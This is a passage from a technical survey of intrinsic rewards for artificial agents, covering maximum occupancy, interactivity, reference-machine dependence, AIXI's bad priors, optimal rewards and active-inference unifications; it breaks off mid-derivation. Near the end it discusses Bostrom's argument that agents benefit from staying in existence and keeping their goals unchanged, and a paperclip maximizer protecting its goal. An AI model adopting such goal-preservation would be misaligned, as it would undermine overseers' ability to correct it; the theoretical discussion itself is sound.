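Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few simple conditions. Rarer paths must count for more, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts. The conditions are reasonable, but they don't determine α, β or γ.

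The principle includes no penalty for death, yet the agent avoids it. A dead agent has only one action, to stay as it is, so both entropies are zero for ever. Dying costs the agent all the variety it would otherwise have had. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

2^[(β H(S′ | s, a) + γ × expected value of the next state) / α]

Suppose α is 1, β is 0, and the agent always has eight actions. Each step is then worth 3 bits, and with γ at 0.9 the whole future is worth 30 bits. If one of the eight actions is fatal at a single step, the agent takes it with a probability of about one in 940 million. With γ at 0.5, the future is worth only 6 bits, and the probability rises to one in 57. How carefully the agent protects its life therefore depends on γ, which the designer picks.

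Kiefer argues that this survival instinct is an implicit constraint in how the model divides the world into actions and states. I think this is right, and it matters in practice. If a designer modelled a fallen robot as still choosing among eight useless motor commands, the robot would still collect 3 bits per step on the ground, so it would have no reason to stay upright. Its empowerment, by contrast, would be zero.

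In simulations, the principle produced lively behaviour. One arena had four connected rooms with food in a corner of each (a different world from the four-room example). The agent could move in eight directions or stay still, and each step used one unit of energy. It roamed through all four rooms but headed almost straight for food when its energy ran low. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a second agent that received reward for eating, adding enough random moves for it to survive equally long. The second agent spent most of its time near one food source. A random walker starved before it had visited much of the arena.

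In another simulation, the agent was a mouse whose food lay within reach of a cat. The mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then run for the food, and it went clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. On the cart with a pole, the occupancy agent kept the pole swinging without letting it fall, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun, although its episodes ended if its body touched the ground or rose too high.

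The mouse and the robot had β set to zero, so only varied actions earned them reward. In another experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made agents in one room of the arena jump about at random, whatever action they chose. A higher β drew the agent into that room, while a higher γ kept it away, because an agent that can't control its movements can't be sure of reaching food.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave an agent a lever that opened and closed a fence around a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when β was zero, and almost always when β equaled α. It did so in the second case because the pet's wandering made the next state less predictable. They call this a basic form of altruism, which seems too strong, since the agent would have treated a randomly bouncing ball the same way.

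*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't see everything. In a grid of 25 cells, two places sometimes held food, and the agent had to visit a place to find out whether it did. The occupancy agent kept switching between the two, while an empowerment agent and an active inference agent mostly stayed near one of them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero "for simplicity", which is sensible in an experiment but isn't a theoretical reason for the choice.

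### Interactivity

An occupancy agent that knows its world perfectly can keep earning reward without learning anything more. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) wanted a goal that an agent can pursue well only if it never stops adapting. They start from the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is always too large for an agent to learn completely, so the agent does best to keep adjusting to the part it is dealing with.

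Their reward, interactivity, descends from an older quantity called predictive information, the mutual information between the past and the future:

predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past)

Predictive information is high when the future could take many forms but can be predicted from the past. Salge and colleagues trace its use in robotics to an earlier principle, homeokinesis, which rewards a robot for acting in ways that its own model predicts well. That reward can lead the robot into a dull, stable routine. Predictive information discourages such a routine because a monotonous past carries little information about the future. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* uses predictive information to drive exploration in robots.

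Lewandowski and colleagues replace the entropies with Kolmogorov complexity, so that the measure applies to a single history. They also place the agent inside its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A suitable pattern of cells can carry out any computation. An agent in such a world is an automaton, a finite group of cells that runs a program. Some of its cells hold its inputs, some its outputs, and the rest its memory, including everything it has learned. The same rules update the agent and its surroundings. Because the grid is infinite, the world is always bigger than the agent.

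Let b be the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs together. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(b_future) − K(b_future | b_past)

If the agent always does the same thing, both terms are close to zero. If it behaves at random, both are large and they cancel. But if it replays a random string of 1,000 bits from its past, the first term is about 1,000 bits and the second is only a few, so the agent scores nearly 1,000.

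To replay the string, the agent has to store it, so a larger memory allows a higher score. Lewandowski and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If C is the agent's capacity and c is some fraction below 1, then

cC − constant < highest possible interactivity ≤ C + constant

The argument for the upper limit is that a full description of the agent is itself a program that generates its behaviour, so the behaviour can't be much more complex than the agent. The argument for the lower limit is based on an agent that stores its history in one part of its memory and uses the rest to search possible futures for one that is complex but follows from that history.

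The upper limit on interactivity seems to need an extra assumption, because behaviour includes inputs, which normally come from outside the agent. If the world played the same million-bit recording over and over, even an agent with almost no memory would have an interactivity of about a million bits, because the formula uses the complete past, not just the part the agent remembers. The argument works when the agent generates its own inputs, as it did in the paper's experiments.

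Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a reference machine. Lewandowski and colleagues propose using the environment itself, since it can run any program. The laws of the agent's world would then determine the length of every description, so the designer wouldn't have to choose a machine. This is an ingenious answer to a main objection to complexity-based rewards, but it isn't always clear which environment is meant. For a robot in a simulated house, the reference machine could be the simulation's rules, the computer that runs it, or the physics of that computer. An agent also can't calculate its score on any of these machines, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

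For a working agent, Lewandowski and colleagues therefore measure complexity by the errors of the agent's own predictor, which forecasts its future behaviour:

1. Use the current policy and a model to generate the next few steps of behaviour.
2. Add up the squared errors that a frozen copy of the predictor makes on them.
3. Add up the squared errors of a second copy that keeps learning along the way.
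4. Subtract the second total from the first, and adjust the policy to increase the difference.

The agent thus looks for behaviour that it can predict only by continuing to learn. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make identical errors and the reward is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it, after which further learning brings no advantage. In this version, a predictor that the designer built replaces the environment as the reference machine.

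In the proof that an agent must keep learning, when applied to automata in general, "learning" means any change to the agent's internal state, so the requirement is weaker than it sounds. An agent that replays a stored string meets it because the agent has to keep track of its place in the string.

In the experiments, the agent had no outside world and observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for the policy. A deep linear network only multiplies and adds, while a nonlinear one also sets negative values to zero between layers (ReLU). Nonlinear networks can represent far more functions, but their interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no structure that the predictor could learn. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, producing slowly changing waves that a fixed predictor could predict for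 a short time and a learning one could predict throughout. Wider linear networks scored slightly higher and deeper ones much higher.

Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear networks lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning after long training. They also point out that with four layers and ten planned steps, the training signal had to pass through the equivalent of 40 layers, which can make training unstable. The collapse may therefore reflect the difficulty of optimizing this reward as much as any limit on what nonlinear agents can do. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity could encourage exploration in ordinary environments, but the agent would first have to learn a model of its environment or another way to estimate the reward.

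### The three rewards in the four rooms

In the four-room example, the agent can enter any room at the next step, wherever it is now. Its one-step empowerment is therefore the same everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one place to another. To compare the rooms, we can count only the choices the agent can make inside each one, as if it could not leave.

| Room | One-step empowerment | Occupancy reward per visit |
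|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 |
| Static room | 0 | 8β |
| Pattern room | 0 | 0 |
| Switch room | 3 bits | 3α |

The static room offers plenty of variety but no control, so only the switch room has any empowerment. An empowerment agent would go there and stay. It wouldn't need to change the switches, since being able to change them is enough, and it would never learn the hidden string.

An occupancy agent collects 3α in the switch room if it picks the eight settings equally often. It collects 8β in the static room, where it has no choices to make but can't predict what it will see. The two rooms are equal when β is three eighths of α, so with α at 1, the agent prefers the switches if β is 0.3 and the static if β is 0.4. The theory gives no reason to choose either value of β. The pattern room scores zero because the original formula uses the world's true probabilities, which assumes that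 the agent knows the string. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version, which uses the agent's beliefs, a first look at the string would also be worth 8β.

If the choice of room also counts as an action, the agent divides its time among the rooms instead of staying in one. With α at 1 and β at 0, all eleven actions are equally likely, so it spends 73% of its time in the switch room. Raising β to 1 makes it spend 96% of its time in the static room. An occupancy agent's reward also depends on how its actions are labelled. If eight buttons all led to the dark room, it would still earn 3α for pressing them in a varied order, whereas the extra buttons would not increase empowerment.

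Interactivity depends on both the room and what the agent does in it. If we ignore the few bits that short programs take up, the dark room gives 0 because it is simple, and the static room gives 0 because its past doesn't help predict its future. The pattern room gives 8 bits once the string is part of the agent's history, however long the agent stays. In the switch room, the agent scores 0 if it always chooses the same setting or chooses at random. But if it remembers 100 random settings from earlier visits and repeats them in order, it scores about 300 bits, and with more memory it could score more.

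## The case that no reward is canonical

Every reward described so far leaves its designer something to choose. The right formula may not have been found yet, but sceptics think there isn't one, for several reasons. Some of the designer's choices come from the mathematics of description length itself. Experiments and proofs suggest that a reward suited to one world, agent or task is often a poor guide to another. And if an agent of any intelligence can have any goal, greater intelligence won't lead all agents to the same reward.

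### How the reference machine changes the reward

A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference between any two universal machines U and V to a constant c, the same for every string x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs, or the length of the longer interpreter if the two directions differ. In practice, as *Law without law* (2017) explains, theorists choose an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it. The choice matters little when strings are long. But compression progress is the difference between two lengths, and that difference may be far smaller than c. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes many thousands of bits, while the discoveries in the four-room example saved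 8 or 16 bits.

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 bits about the height of the tide and 1,000 bits showing which of the first thousand whole numbers are prime. It has time to study only one record. Machine A has a built-in instruction for sine waves, and machine B has one for testing primes. A program on either machine can define the missing instruction in 250 bits.

| Discovery | Rule on machine A | Saving on A | Rule on machine B | Saving on B |
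|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tide follows a sine wave | 50 bits | 950 bits | 300 bits | 700 bits |
| The record marks the primes | 300 bits | 700 bits | 50 bits | 950 bits |

An agent should study the tide if it uses machine A and the primes if it uses machine B. The invariance theorem holds here, with c at 250 bits. It guarantees that the two machines give the same ranking only if the savings on one machine differ by more than 500 bits, because changing machines can lengthen one rule by 250 bits and shorten the other by as much. Changing machines would still reverse the ranking if the records were longer. With a million bits in each, the savings would be 999,950 and 999,700 bits, which are nearly equal but still differ by only 250 bits.

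Information gain depends on the machine because the machine determines the agent's prior. If two hypotheses have equally long descriptions, an experiment that decides between them has an expected gain of 1 bit. On a machine where one description is ten bits longer, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1, and the same experiment has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits.

The disagreement can be much larger. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines tossing a coin a million times and writing down the results. On an ordinary machine, a random program produces this string with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a second machine that prints the string if its program is a single 0, and otherwise removes a leading 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but it produces the string with a probability above one half. The standard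 theory gives no reason to prefer the ordinary machine, even though the second one looks rigged.

### Priors that experience doesn't correct

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of universal Turing machine because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the machine changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for this reason AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

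Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, however poor.
2. Define an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows this policy, but pays nothing for ever once it departs from it.
3. Give this environment most of the prior weight, and leave a small share for AIXI's ordinary beliefs. The ratio of the second weight to the first is ε.

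While AIXI follows the policy, both sets of beliefs predict the same observations, so their weights never change. AIXI expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from leaving the policy, so it stays as long as it expects more than ε from following it. Suppose the task is to predict bits, and the policy gets only every third bit right. The policy earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. With ε at 0.1, AIXI expects at most about 0.09 from leaving the policy, so it never tries guessing.

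A natural defence, requiring that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs, does not exclude every dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine also needs few extra bits to run the dogmatic machine's programs if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing". Someone also still has to choose the ordinary machine used for comparison.

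Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" applies to an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps m. The prior comes from a machine that uses the first m bits of every program to scramble the agent's actions. Every action then leads to the same results on average over all programs, so all policies are equally good. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits.

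One reply in the online forum discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* is that a good prior wouldn't favour any one world so strongly that the agent stopped exploring. That is probably true, but someone would have to define a good prior. The dogmatic prior also restricts an agent less if the agent seeks information. It can hold such an agent back only while the agent expects to learn enough from the approved policy. With a finite list of hypotheses, the agent eventually stops expecting this, and what happens after a forbidden action is then one of the few things left to discover. Leike and Hutter themselves suggest that exploring as knowledge-seeking agents do would ease the problem. The prior still determines what the agent investigates first, so the machine still affects its behaviour.

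### Could the world supply the machine?

Müller tried to find weights that would favour natural machines. He started from the idea that rigged machines are hard to imitate. In his example, the rigged machine starts to behave like the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. In a random walk over machines, each random bit would turn the current machine into another. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as the weights.

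Müller proved that no such shares exist when the walk can reach every universal machine. Some machines form an endless chain in which each imitates the next with probability ever closer to 1, so the walk can drift along the chain and never return. He thinks any other attempt will fail too. Renaming all strings by a fixed rule turns each machine into another that does the same work on the renamed strings, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either set of names. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but the same renaming turns one such set into another, so someone has to choose between them.

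The best reply comes from Lewandowski and colleagues, who propose, for interactivity, that the laws of the agent's own world should provide the machine. Those laws are facts from outside mathematics, so they might give a reason to prefer one set of names over another. But the agent doesn't know the laws at the start, so it needs some other machine until it discovers them. Someone must also decide how to read strings from physical events.

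*From AGI to ASI* suggests a more practical version: gather as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a general predictor on it. Whatever resembled the training data would then count as simple. Someone has to decide which sources are interesting, and a predictor trained on text would assign high surprise to different things than one trained on video would. The two might agree more as their datasets grew, which would make the choice of sources matter less in practice, but the theory still wouldn't determine which sources to use.

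### What the agent can perceive and consider

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the designer would still have to decide which hypotheses the agent can consider. In the four-room example, the information seeker went straight to the pattern room because it knew the hidden string never changes. An agent whose hypotheses treat each of the eight positions there as a coin of unknown bias expects no more information from the pattern room than from the static room, so it has no reason to visit the pattern room first.

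Sensors matter just as much. If the designer left out the last three bits of the agent's view, empowerment in the switch room would fall from 3 bits to zero, although the switches would still work. *Agent-centric learning* describes how an agent that maximizes its control over states defined by a designer may adapt to the quirks of the definition. It may also adapt too closely to one place. In the video game *Minecraft*, it might build a wooden fortress that suits a forest but is little use in a desert.

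The proposed solution measures the agent's control over its own knowledge instead. The agent keeps a library, for example of short programs that play melodies, and its reward depends on how many different libraries it could reliably turn this one into. The designer must choose which operations the agent can perform on the programs, such as combining two or changing a parameter, and how many operations to look ahead. The reward also depends on tasks, because new programs enter the library only after proving useful in one.

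For a robot that already exists, the reward can reasonably use everything its body can perceive. A software agent has no body to set that limit, so someone has to decide what counts as an observation.

The choice of horizon raises a similar difficulty. According to *From AGI to ASI*, no way of weighing near rewards against distant ones is uniquely best for tasks without a fixed end. A short horizon can also cancel the effect of a bad prior. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI predicts bits well if it looks only one step ahead, because it ignores the threat of zero reward later. The weights in the maximum occupancy principle and the prior preferences in active inference are also choices that the underlying theories don't determine.

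### Rewards that suit one world and one agent

Instead of looking for a reward without arbitrary choices, we could ask which reward works best. Singh and colleagues define an optimal reward for a given agent, a distribution over worlds, and a fitness function that scores everything that happens during the agent's life. It is the reward r with the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

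Here F is the fitness function, and h is the history of an agent that learns only from the reward r in a world drawn at random. Similarly, an animal learns from hunger and pain but not from a count of its descendants.

In their first experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

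Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each of which gave one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was as follows.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward led to higher fitness than any reward based only on hunger, even though fitness itself depended only on hunger. It was 0.04 lower when a hungry agent was also thirsty. Every reward that did better than the best hunger-only one included a penalty of this kind, and 0.04 was the best size. When relieving thirst raised the reward too much, the agent drank often but didn't eat enough.

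The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat in the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent learned to open boxes long before they contained anything. When the food appeared, this agent could start eating at once, while an agent with the best reward based only on hunger still had to learn that boxes contained food.

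The reward for opening boxes works because food in these worlds always comes in boxes. It doesn't measure learning, even though the box-opening looks like curiosity. It would be useless in the world with food and water, just as a penalty for thirst would be useless in the world with boxes.

The best reward also depends on the agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. A perfect planner that knew the fitness function could use fitness as its reward. A weaker agent needs extra guidance from its reward, and which guidance helps depends on the agent's limitations.

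A defender of curiosity could reply that these searches couldn't have found it, because the candidate rewards depended only on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, and none of them measured learning. In a much wider range of worlds, water and boxes would matter less on average, and something like information gain might be the best reward. This is plausible, but the best reward would still depend on the fitness function and on how common each kind of world was. The argument also becomes weaker as agents improve, because a perfect planner doesn't need an extra reward to guide it.

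### Preparing for tasks nobody has set

An agent could instead practise a set of skills, which are labelled policies, before it has a task. A popular method chooses skills that can be identified from the states the agent visits, by maximizing the mutual information I(s; z) between the state s and the skill's label z. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how well this prepares an agent for a task when the world has a finite number of states and rewards depend only on the state.

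A policy can be represented by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, every policy is a point inside a triangle. In general, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward corresponds to a direction, and the best policy is the point farthest in that direction, so some corner is always optimal. Every corner is also optimal for some reward. An agent with a skill for every corner could therefore handle any new task by choosing the right skill.

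Maximizing mutual information puts every skill at a corner, so each skill is optimal for some task, but it generally misses most of the corners. All the skills the agent uses must have the same divergence from their average. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the shared divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so apart from special coincidences there can be at most |S| different skills. If the agent has |A| actions, there can be as many as |A|^|S| corners. A world with ten states and four actions might have over a million corners, but the method would find at most ten. Adding more skill labels only produces duplicate skills. Eysenbach and colleagues know of no practical method that finds every corner.

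They do prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose an agent starts a new task with a certain pattern of visits to the states, and pays a price for changing it:

cost = reward lost compared with the best policy + divergence of the new pattern from the old one

The agent changes its pattern to minimize this penalty. Starting from the average of the skills gives the smallest penalty in the worst case, when an opponent picks the reward. In the four-room example, with each room treated as one state, each of the four skills is to stay in a different room, and their average spends a quarter of the time in each. The penalty is then at most 2 bits, whichever room the new task favours. An agent that started with 70% of its time in the dark room and 10% in each of the others could face a penalty of about 3.3 bits.

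The guarantee assumes that the agent can change its pattern of visits directly and exactly. A real agent has to adjust its policy and then explore to find out how its visits change, so Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation idealized. The best starting point also depends on what counts as a state. If the designer divides the dark room into two halves, there are five corners instead of four, and the agent should start by spending two fifths of its time in the dark.

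The limit on skills doesn't apply to an agent that learns how its world works and makes a plan once it has a task. Eysenbach and colleagues mention theoretical work on "reward-free" learning, which aims to collect broad enough data instead of learning a set of skills. For ten states and four actions, a table of every transition's probability has only 400 entries, and the agent could use it to calculate the best policy for any reward. In a small world, training without rewards can therefore prepare an agent for every task, and information gain is a sensible guide for that training. In a world too large to learn completely, the agent has to choose what to learn, and the best choice depends on the tasks it will later face.

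### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If this orthogonality thesis is right, sufficiently intelligent agents would not all have to want the same thing. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and an agent with a great deal of this skill could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate digits of π forever. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple agent might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

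Bostrom allows that some goals may be irrational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at making plans.

The thesis rules out only one way for a designer to find a canonical reward, which is to rely on greater intelligence to produce the right goal. A reward formula could still be free of arbitrary choices, even if agents with other goals were possible.

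Bostrom also argues that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping one's final goals unchanged, help with almost any final goal. *Agent-centric learning* presents empowerment as an attempt to measure something similarly useful. That usefulness is a good reason for an agent with other goals to seek empowerment, but not for making empowerment the only goal, because an agent with no other goal would preserve its options without having any reason to use them.

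Some critics hold that goals are "oblique" to intelligence, meaning that the two are neither independent nor certain to converge. One of their arguments is that we can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 20%, values an umbrella at 10 points if it rains, and loses 1 point by carrying it if it doesn't. On average, taking the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Another person thinks the chance is 50% and puts the benefit at 4 points and the loss at 1.6. The average is again 1.2, so both take the umbrella despite their different beliefs and values.

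The critics add that greater intelligence changes the concepts an agent uses to define its goals. An agent that wants paperclips may later describe the world in terms of quantum fields, and then it has to decide what counts as a paperclip. It may also realize on reflection that two things it valued differently are alike in every way that matters.

These arguments count against the strongest version of the orthogonality thesis, in which giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond calculating how to achieve it. But they don't support a canonical reward. The same critics reject full convergence, because even an ideally rational agent needs a prior and values that rationality doesn't provide. The umbrella example also makes the choice of reference machine seem more important. If different beliefs can have the same effect on behaviour as different goals, then choosing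 an agent's prior partly determines what it will do, just as choosing its goal would.

In 2026, others argued that competition favours minds that value intelligence for its own sake. They accepted that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, but thought it would lose to one of these minds. Each time its understanding of the world improved, the maximizer would have to work out again what a paperclip was, while its rival could put that effort into becoming more capable. They pointed to humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction but who now build particle colliders and study abstract mathematics.

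It is unclear whether this extra effort would be large enough to matter. A paperclip maximizer could gather resources and improve itself just as its rival would, and make the paperclips later. It would also have a reason to protect its original goal, since it is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. One agent might get so far ahead that competition ends, and supporters of the selection argument take this possibility most seriously. They reply that staying ahead would still require great intelligence. But an agent can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Even if they are right about selection, a designer who wanted to use intelligence as the reward would need a way to measure it.

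### Averaging over every reward

The measure of intelligence on which AIXI has the highest possible score doesn't choose a single reward. It averages over the rewards of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy, ν is an environment, and V is the policy's expected discounted reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer could make Υ the agent's goal, so that it tries to do well under whatever reward it meets. The weights would still depend on the reference machine, even though this goal looks fairer than a single chosen reward.

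Suppose AIXI first presses the left button. In one possible environment, an agent that presses left first receives a reward of 0 forever, and any other agent receives 1 forever. Leike and Hutter show that some universal priors give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under such a prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", some prior brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

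AIXI's other guarantee is that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This doesn't depend on the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter show that it is true of every policy. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions, and another environment rewards the given policy's action and punishes the rival's.

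An agent's average performance over all possible worlds may also be a poor guide to its performance in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this point with a self-driving car. An agent designed to do well on average over all computable worlds would be a dangerous driver at first, while a car built with knowledge of roads would do better here and worse in most worlds without roads. To give more weight to worlds like ours, we would have to decide which worlds those are.

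Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the average wouldn't provide an intrinsic reward. For every environment, there is another that differs only in giving a reward of 1 − r wherever the first gives r. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a "symmetric" prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores one half, a natural choice. If each environment has the same weight as its opposite, and we leave aside environments that stop early, any agent that can't observe its rewards also scores one half, because it behaves the same way in both environments and its rewards across the two average one half. To score higher, an agent has to observe a reward that comes from outside.

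## Whether the proposals are versions of one principle

Several papers derive two or more of these rewards from a common formula, but each derivation leaves the designer a choice that determines which reward results. If the rewards were one objective written in different notation, a designer would no longer have to choose among them, and it would seem less of a coincidence that researchers with such different starting points arrived at them.

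### One loop, many motives

Active inference combines a way of updating beliefs, a way of scoring plans and a way of picking actions. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separated these parts to see which could be replaced. Their agent remembers everything it has observed and done. For every plan it might follow, its model gives probabilities for future observations, hidden states and the unknown rules of the world. A motivation function M then scores each plan:

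score of a plan = M(predictions for all plans, this plan)

Expected free energy, empowerment, predictive information and information gain can each replace M. Switching between them changes what the agent pursues but not how it learns. The construction assumes finitely many observations, states and actions, and rules that do not change.

Biehl and colleagues also found one exact identity. Some versions of expected free energy include a "novelty" term for what the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters, which is the same as the information gain that knowledge-seeking agents maximize. The preferred observations in expected free energy have no such counterpart. Biehl and colleagues describe them as externally specified and mostly leave them out, noting that a designer could add them to any of the other motives. If anything, their framework counts against a single principle, because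 it allows one motive to be replaced with another.

Even within active inference, different derivations can give different rewards. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) has the agent minimize one divergence for both perception and action, without using expected free energy. The resulting objective for perception is ordinary variational free energy, while the one for action differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term.

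### One divergence, many targets

The broadest unification comes from Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, whose co-authors include Friston. Let x stand for everything the agent observes, and z for other variables such as its beliefs, actions or skills. The agent has an actual distribution p over both, which it can partly change, and a target distribution τ. It minimizes the divergence between them:

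D( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) )

Perception reduces this divergence by changing the agent's beliefs, and action reduces it by changing what the agent observes. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* calls this divergence a reasonable proxy for matching the preferred observations alone, since it is an upper bound on the divergence for observations alone.

The target guides action only when the agent looks ahead, because actions can change future observations but not past ones, according to the same 2021 work.

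Rearranging the divergence gives

D( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = E[ D( p(x | z) ‖ τ(x) ) ] − E[ log₂ τ(z | x) − log₂ p(z) ]

The first term is small when the agent observes what the target favours. The second expectation is at most the mutual information between x and z, and it gets closer to that limit as the target better captures how the two are related. An agent that minimizes the divergence therefore has a reason to increase this mutual information. Which reward this amounts to depends on what z stands for:

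| What z stands for | Does the target link z to the observations? | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | No | Varied actions |
| Actions | Yes | Empowerment |
| Skills | Yes | Skills that the observations can identify |
| Hidden states or model parameters | Yes | Information gain |

The empowerment in this table measures how much information the agent's actual actions carry, whereas Klyubin's original version measures the most that its actions could carry. In the switch room, an agent that always leaves the switches at zero has 3 bits of empowerment by the original definition and none by this one. Hafner and colleagues describe the original as keeping options open and this version as using them.

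The designer also has to choose the target, and depending on that choice, the same formula can favour any of three rooms in the four-room example. Let x be the eight bits the agent sees and z the pattern room's hidden string. If the target sets x to eight zeros whatever z is, the divergence is zero in the dark room. If the target sets x equal to z, the divergence is zero during a visit to the pattern room. If the target makes x and z random and independent, the divergence is zero in the static room.

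Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can describe any system if the target is unrestricted, since we can define the target as whatever the system ends up doing. They suggest using a flexible world model as the target. The agent would then seek observations in proportion to how well its model could learn to predict them, and task rewards would be optional. This narrows the choice, but the designer still has to decide which models the agent can learn, much as Schmidhuber's designer has to pick a compressor. The paper contains no experiments, and Hafner and colleagues leave testing this suggestion to future work.

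### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer describes active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy as ways of maximizing entropy under constraints. The constraint in active inference is a model of what the agent should observe, while empowerment requires the agent to control the variety it creates.

One step in the argument is that, without preferences, minimizing expected free energy maximizes the mutual information between hidden states and observations. Kiefer reasons that agents choose hidden states by acting, so maximizing this information in effect maximizes empowerment. That is true only if the agent controls the hidden states. For example, a first visit to the pattern room gives the agent 8 bits of information about a hidden string but no control over it.

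Another step equates the information that plans π carry about the final observation o with H(π) − H(o | π). The correct expression is H(o) − H(o | π), and the two are equal only when plans and observations have the same entropy. Suppose eight buttons all lead to the dark room, and the agent presses them equally often. The paper's expression gives 3 bits, but the correct value is zero because the choice of button doesn't affect what the agent sees. Giving the occupancy reward a negative β makes it favour varied actions with predictable results, which Kiefer calls an approximation to empowerment. However, it would still reward pressing the eight buttons, even though they give the agent no empowerment.

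In this account, "maximize entropy" doesn't determine what a designer should build until someone specifies the constraints. Kiefer points out that death, realistically modelled, would break down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings and so increase entropy. An occupancy agent should then find death attractive, unless its designer has already specified what counts as the agent and what counts as one of its actions.

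### Does AIXI maximize empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the stronger claim that AIXI, which maximizes an external reward, also minimizes free energy and maximizes empowerment. If they are right, optimal pursuit of any reward would also maximize empowerment, which would be a strong argument for treating empowerment as canonical.

Their argument goes through Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching every possible future. Let π* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of its own policy. Hayashi and Takahashi derive

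variational empowerment = I(A; S′) − E[ Σ D( π* ‖ ζ ) ]

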